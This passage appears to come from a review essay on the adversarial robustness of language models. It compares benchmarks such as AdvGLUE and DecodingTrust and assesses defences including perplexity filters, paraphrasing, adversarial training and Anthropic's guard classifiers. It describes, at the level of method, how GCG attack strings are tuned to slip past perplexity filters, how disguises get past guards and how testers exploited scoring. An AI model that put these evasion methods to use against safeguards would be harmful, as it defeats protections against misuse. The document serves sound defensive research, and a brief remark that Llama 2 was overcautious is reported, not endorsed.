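Under ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about equally unlikely to produce toxic text. Under jailbreak instructions, both produced at least one toxic continuation for nearly every text, including harmless ones, so that measure could not separate them. But GPT-4's most toxic continuations were worse. On the harmless texts, they scored 0.91 for toxicity on average, compared with 0.76 for GPT-3.5.

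*DecodingTrust* found the same pattern with stereotypes. It measured how often each model agreed with prejudiced statements when told to ignore its content rules, and again when also told to be biased against a particular group. The extra instruction raised agreement by 53.5 percentage points for GPT-4 and 34.6 for GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that GPT-4 was easier to mislead because it follows instructions more precisely, including harmful ones. Following instructions precisely may also have helped it on AdvGLUE, where it gave an answer outside the permitted labels 0.24% of the time, compared with 2.12% for GPT-3.5.

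Zou and colleagues' jailbreak test ranks the two models in the opposite order. Their meaningless strings worked much more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, perhaps partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. AdvGLUE's ranking therefore matches one jailbreak test but not another. Jailbreak results also conflict for the Qwen3 models in the previous section, where the largest model was the hardest to break with one attack and the easiest with another. When jailbreak tests rank the same models differently, no text benchmark can match all of them.

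Broader comparisons have not settled whether the two kinds of test rank models similarly. TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tested 16 models on six aspects of trustworthiness, including safety and robustness. According to a review, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), open models generally resisted jailbreaks less well than proprietary ones, though the Llama 2 models had strong safeguards and were overcautious. The review discusses robustness separately and does not compare how the models rank on the two. *TrustLDM* (2026) cites another 2024 study, by Mo and colleagues, which found that open models with stronger general capabilities were not necessarily more trustworthy.

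### What happened to the older tests

The older benchmarks were meant to measure how well models withstand adversarial text. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested several models on five AdvGLUE tasks and the hardest part of ANLI in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*. None of the models was trained on these tests, although the DeBERTa model used for entailment had already been trained on that kind of task. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, which the paper calls the attack success rate. It must be the plain error rate, because the paper lists random guessing at 50% on tasks with two labels.

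| Task | Guessing | DeBERTa-large | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50.0 | 66.9 | 44.6 | 39.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 50.0 | 39.7 | 55.1 | 18.0 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 66.7 | 64.5 | 44.6 | 32.2 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 50.0 | 60.5 | 34.6 | 24.7 |
| Matching questions to answers | 50.0 | 46.6 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| ANLI, hardest part | 66.7 | 69.3 | 62.9 | 55.3 |

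ChatGPT made the fewest mistakes on every task, but it still misjudged two in five sentiment examples and more than half of the ANLI examples. The AdvGLUE samples were small, with 78 to 148 texts per task.

The paper's other results are weak evidence about the effect of model size. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical error rates on all six tasks. Both models may have given the same answer to almost every question, or the table may contain a copying error.

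Newer models made further progress on ANLI. *DecodingTrust* reports that the ANLI examples in AdvGLUE fooled GPT-3.5 61.1% of the time and GPT-4 36.8% of the time. The BERT-era models in the AdvGLUE study had answered at most 27% of them correctly.

### Whether ChatGPT had seen the answers

A model can also score higher on an old test because it saw the test in training. ANLI appeared in 2020 and AdvGLUE in 2021, and ChatGPT was trained on a great deal of internet text from up to 2021. Wang, Hu and colleagues worried that ChatGPT had been trained on datasets from before 2022, so they used only newer datasets to test it on unfamiliar text. They still used ANLI and AdvGLUE to test it on adversarial text.

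Comparing the two studies gives a rough check on whether ChatGPT had memorised AdvGLUE's public answers. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* used the part of AdvGLUE whose answers are public, while *DecodingTrust* used the test set, which is not public. Memorisation should have lowered the error rate on the public part, but the average over the same five tasks was 29.9% there and 29.8% on the test set. The two studies used slightly different versions of the model and different prompts, but there is no sign that memorising the attacked texts helped much.

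AdvGLUE's attacks altered existing GLUE questions whose answers were already public. The check can't rule out that a model had memorized the original questions and answers, which could give it an advantage on the altered versions in both parts of the benchmark.

### Fixed examples and fresh attacks

A fixed test can stop measuring the worst case even if none of its examples leak. The attacks used to build AdvGLUE mostly targeted BERT and RoBERTa, so the benchmark can make other models look more robust than they are. This error probably grows as models become less like BERT.

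AdvGLUE++ shows how much newly generated attack texts can change the result. To build it, *DecodingTrust* reran five of the older word-changing attacks, including TextFooler, against three open chat models (Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B), then tested OpenAI's models on the resulting texts.

| Source of the adversarial text | GPT-4 accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE, built against BERT-like models | 78.2 | 67.4 |
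| AdvGLUE++, built against Alpaca | 55.6 | 49.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, built against Vicuna | 59.0 | 50.4 |
| AdvGLUE++, built against StableVicuna | 63.3 | 59.7 |

TextFooler's examples in the original AdvGLUE fooled GPT-4 24.9% of the time. Its new examples did so 40.9% of the time when researchers built them against Alpaca and 57.2% when they built them against Vicuna. The 2019 attack thus regained much of the effectiveness it seemed to have lost when its examples were built against newer models. This supports the older claim that models stay breakable, even though GPT-4 looked fairly robust on the original benchmark.

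Some of the drop may come from invalid examples. On the duplicate-question task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 92.2% on AdvGLUE to 23.1% on the examples built against Alpaca, and GPT-3.5's fell to 24.6%. Both models did far worse than guessing, and the stronger one did no better than the weaker one, so the edits may have changed the right answers. But this task does not account for the whole drop, because GPT-4's average still falls from 75.4% to 62.1% without it.

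GPT-4 stayed ahead of GPT-3.5 on all three new sets, so the newer attacks changed the scores much more than the order of these two models. AdvGLUE++ is also a fixed set, and none of its attacks targeted GPT-4 itself, so an attack that did could lower its accuracy further. Running a new attack against each model would measure its worst-case accuracy on text better than either benchmark does. But this would still test whether the model labels text correctly, and Llama 2 Chat was mediocre at that even though it resisted the jailbreak instructions better than any other model.

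## Whether the lessons about defences carried over

Fixed test sets are even less reliable for judging defences than for ranking models, because a developer can build a defence that stops the known examples and little else. Researchers had already learned this from image and text classifiers, where defences usually failed against attacks they were not trained on. Most defences for chat models have failed in the same way. Guard classifiers, which block prompts or replies they label harmful, are a partial exception. People still get past the best of them, but doing so now takes much more work.

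### Robust training for BERT and RoBERTa

In adversarial training, developers look for the model parameters θ that minimise

E[ max L(x̃, θ) ], with the maximum taken over all x̃ in A.

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its average loss low when each training text is altered by the most damaging edit from a set the developers prepare for. It doesn't guarantee anything about edits outside that set. Finding the most damaging edit is slow for text, because words don't change gradually. Many methods instead make small changes to the vectors that represent the words, in the hope that the protection carries over to real edits.

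Wang and colleagues, who built AdvGLUE, tested three such methods, called SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, ordinary training | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 |
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary training | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |

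SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points and lowered BERT's by 3.4. RoBERTa's gain came from a single entailment task, RTE, where accuracy rose by 25 points on only 304 examples. On the other four tasks, its average score fell by almost two points. FreeLB made practically no difference overall, and InfoBERT made results worse.

These scores may still flatter the defences, because AdvGLUE is a fixed set and nobody attacked the defended models directly.

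Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) test the claim more directly in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a film-review classifier on examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that changes individual characters. The classifier's accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%. Its accuracy under TextFooler, which swaps whole words and wasn't used in the training, rose from 17.8% to 22.4%, about a quarter of the gain under DeepWordBug.

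### Robustness that came from distorted confidence

Raina and colleagues' main finding is that some defences only appear to work. TextFooler uses changes in the classifier's confidence to choose its edits, so it has no basis for choosing them if the classifier is always almost 100% confident.

A classifier turns a raw score l for each label into a confidence with

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T),

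where T is a number called the temperature. Suppose the two labels have scores of 4 and 0, and deleting a word reduces the 4 to 2. At a temperature of 1, confidence falls from 98% to 88%, and the attack program learns that the word matters. At a temperature of 0.1, confidence stays within a millionth of a percentage point of 100%. The classifier chooses the same label at either temperature, so the same edits will fool it, but the program can no longer find them easily.

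The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, first with the attack as supplied and then after the attacker has corrected the confidence.

| Classifier | Attack as supplied (%) | Confidence corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | – |
| Same classifier, low temperature | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| DDi-AT, an adversarial training method | 56.5 | 18.4 |

The low-temperature classifier looked three times as robust, although its labels had not changed. DDi-AT produced the same effect by accident, because one step in its training made the classifier extremely overconfident. An attacker can undo the effect by rescaling the scores to sensible levels, searching for edits on the rescaled copy, and applying them to the original. This requires access to the scores, which some services do not provide.

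Raina and colleagues also found a defence that helped against unfamiliar attacks. They raised the temperature to 200 during training, which forces the model to keep the raw scores of different labels further apart. With the model's confidence corrected, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by one point. The older claim is therefore too strong if it means that defences never help against unfamiliar attacks. But TextFooler still changed the improved classifier's label on about 69% of the reviews it had labelled correctly.

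### Why the attacker should know the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Accuracy under a single attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and that bound can be far too high if the defence happens to interfere with that attack, as DDi-AT did. Carlini and colleagues showed that the failed attacks of June 2023 were inconclusive for a similar reason, because the attack programs were too weak to distinguish robust defences from fragile ones.

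Computer security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a system works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most research on defending chat models dropped that assumption. Developers tested their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or ran a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in classifier research a decade earlier.

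### Filtering, paraphrasing and training in 2023

One early study did try adaptive attacks. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested several standard kinds of defence against GCG, a search for meaningless attack strings that Zou and colleagues had published about five weeks earlier.

The first was a filter that blocked unlikely text, meaning any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain harmful request in a test collection. It caught essentially all of GCG's prompts. The researchers then changed GCG's goal to

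(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity,

where L_target is low when the model starts to comply, L_perplexity is low when the text looks natural, and α sets the balance between the two. With α at 0.1, nearly all the prompts passed the basic filter. A stricter version that checked ten tokens at a time still stopped 80% of them, and by then the added strings worked hardly better than sending the plain request. Shortening the strings from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, raising average success to 52% and the share that passed the stricter filter to 32%.

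The stricter filter also blocked about 9% of ordinary prompts, too many for most products. Its success depended on GCG's difficulty in producing natural text. Howe and colleagues later found that another program, BEAST, usually left the highest perplexity in a text unchanged.

The second defence had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model saw it, which usually removed the attack string.

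| Target model | Attack, no defence (%) | Attack, prompt paraphrased (%) | Plain request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing almost eliminated the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of replies to ordinary prompts by roughly 10% to 15%. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to a paraphrasing model could make it reproduce an attack string exactly. They did not test how easily an attacker could do this without access to the model's internals.

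In the third defence, the researchers mixed handwritten harmful prompts, together with refusals, into a model's training data. GCG succeeded 96% of the time before this training and 95% after it. The result fits the older claim, since the training covered handwritten prompts and GCG used optimised strings. It is a weak test, though, because the training barely taught the model to refuse, and even the best version still answered 89% of plain harmful requests.

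Jain and colleagues left GCG's strings out of their adversarial training because each one could take hours to produce. An attack on an image classifier can succeed after a single calculation of how the pixels affect the output, while GCG has to run the model thousands of times. They estimate that the difference in computation is five to six orders of magnitude. Adversarial training, the strongest defence for images, therefore takes a very large amount of computation for chat models. The same difference makes defences that increase the attacker's work more worthwhile.

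For these reasons, they proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget in tests rather than how far the attacker may change a text. They also argued that defences with secret parts deserve more credit than academic researchers usually give them, pointing out that Apple's Face ID gets much of its security from keeping its model private. They cautioned that better attack programs might soon remove the advantage.

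### Adaptive attacks on newer defences

In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues made a more serious attempt at adversarial training. They trained a chat model on GCG strings and kept updating the strings as the model learned to refuse them. The model resisted GCG far better than other chat models, but the training helped much less against attacks written in ordinary language. Nasr and colleagues note a similar limit for image classifiers. Only training that keeps generating new attacks has made them meaningfully robust, and only to the kinds of attack used in that training.

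In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking 12 recent defences for chat models, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, while the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The defences worked in quite different ways, so one bad idea cannot explain the result.

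This is the best evidence that the older lesson about defences carried over. It does not show how much computing the attacks needed, because the researchers deliberately allowed themselves a large amount and asked only whether each defence could be broken. It also leaves out the better-funded guards that some companies run around their own models.

### Guard classifiers and the return of label flipping

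Some guard classifiers are the same kind of model that the older research attacked. Three of the four guards that Nasr and colleagues tested were BERT models with further training, like those TextFooler attacked in 2019.

To get past a guard, the attacker has to flip its label, but a flipped label is no longer enough. Let G be a guard that returns 1 for text it blocks, x′ the attacker's prompt and r the chat model's reply. Let U return 1 if the reply is useful to the attacker. In a system that checks both prompts and replies, the attacker needs

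G(x′) = 0, G(r) = 0 and U(r) = 1.

The first two conditions are label flips, and the third makes them harder to achieve because a disguise that hides a request from the guard may also confuse the chat model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They took two attacks of a kind that had evaded the company's earlier guards and applied the same disguises to the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the plain questions correctly, but only 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. An attacker who used either disguise would get many wrong answers, and someone without training might not notice them. However, one disguise reduced accuracy much less than the other, which suggests that attackers could find others that reduce it even less.

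### Anthropic's first guards

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system those attacks had evaded. The system starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what its two classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many harmful and harmless examples. Other programs then translate, reword and disguise the examples, and the researchers train the classifiers on the results.

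One guard checks the user's prompt. The other checks the reply as the chat model generates it, and after each token estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the reply at once.

The aim was to prevent any universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. The participants knew how the system was built and could see which of their answers had passed, so they could adapt their attacks to it.

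The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged a reply.

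Many of the best reports also took advantage of the scoring. Some participants reworded a question until it was close to harmless, and others elicited very long replies that earned points for marginally relevant details. The rewording created a problem similar to one in the label-flipping studies, where an edit that changed a text's meaning could pass as a successful attack.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it impractical however well it stopped attackers.

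The team then built a less restrictive version for chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to under 5% with the guards. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the guards increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Larger guards were more robust than smaller ones, as Howe and colleagues found for most other classifiers.

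Some of the automated attacks used methods that were absent from the guards' training, so the result is evidence against the strong form of the older claim. But the attacks came from a prepared collection, and nobody adapted them to the finished guards. The researchers also used their jailbreak collection to set the threshold at which the guards blocked a text, which may have improved the score. Human testers had spent their thousands of hours on the earlier, impractical prototype.

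### The 2026 guards

Further human testing exposed a weakness in the two-guard design. The second guard checked replies without the prompts, so it could miss harm that was recognisable only from the prompt and reply together. The filter that Dinan and colleagues retrained in 2019 had a similar problem with messages that were offensive only in context.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a guard that reads each reply together with its prompt. This made the system more expensive, so they added a cheaper first check. In the final version, that check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chat model already calculates while writing. It costs almost nothing to run. When the probe's score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate guard examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

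z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_guard.

Paid attackers tested each design with eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (two guards = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate guards | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
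| One guard reading prompt and reply | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Cheap first check, then full guard | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe first, then full guard | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system uses less than a twentieth of the computing power of the two-guard system, which makes it much easier for a company to keep the guards running on all its traffic.

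The improvement in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single case. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. The team also changed the questions and payments partway through the series of tests, and the systems protected different Claude models.

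The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. In the paper's own comparison, however, the two-guard system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Most of the apparent improvement therefore did not come from the last redesign.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but one may still exist. Participants found none for the third system in the table either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

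### How long a jailbreak takes

Independent testers have also found that jailbreaks now take longer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

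AISI says the increase is limited to certain models and certain kinds of harmful request, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection still varies from company to company. A model can therefore be hard to jailbreak for help with biological weapons but easy to jailbreak for another kind of harmful request.

AISI's testers were still jailbreaking models in 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished in The Indian Express, reports that they needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, and that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

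These six hours are not comparable with the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system, because the topics, testers and standards for success were different. The 30 hours also leave out the time spent by everyone who failed. Anthropic's participants spent 1,736 hours in total and found one such vulnerability, so that total is a better estimate of how long an attacker of average skill should expect to spend. A skilled team with its own software may need far less time.

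### Whether a higher cost counts as progress

Arguably, nothing important has changed. Earlier researchers said that defended models would still break in the worst case, and AISI has broken every system it has tested. Nasr and colleagues write that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on a cluster of ordinary hardware is not secure in the sense that good encryption is. By that standard, a defence that takes six or even 30 hours to jailbreak has failed. One person can also find a jailbreak and share it, just as anyone could reuse the trigger phrases that Wallace and colleagues found in 2019.

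The case for progress is that many real attackers have less skill, time and patience than a government laboratory, and a partial jailbreak may not give them enough information. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a scientific process that has many steps. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the process has ten independent steps, the chance of detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation probably overstates the protection, because a determined attacker can return to a failed step, try another method or look elsewhere for the missing information.

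Sharing a jailbreak is also less useful when the company can respond. A published attack on a BERT classifier would keep working on that classifier indefinitely. AISI reports the jailbreaks it finds to the developers, who try to fix them. A company can also retrain a guard without retraining the chat model behind it. An attack that took 30 hours to find may work for only a short time, although an attacker who keeps it secret can use it for longer.

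For companies that run guards on their own servers, the case for progress is stronger than the case against it. Earlier researchers mostly studied whether an attack existed, and defenders are still little better at ruling attacks out. Those researchers paid much less attention to how long an attack takes to find, how good the resulting answers are and how quickly the defender can respond. Guards have made a measurable difference to all three.

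Guards offer much less protection for open models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without a guard. Jain and colleagues also point out that an attacker with the model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.
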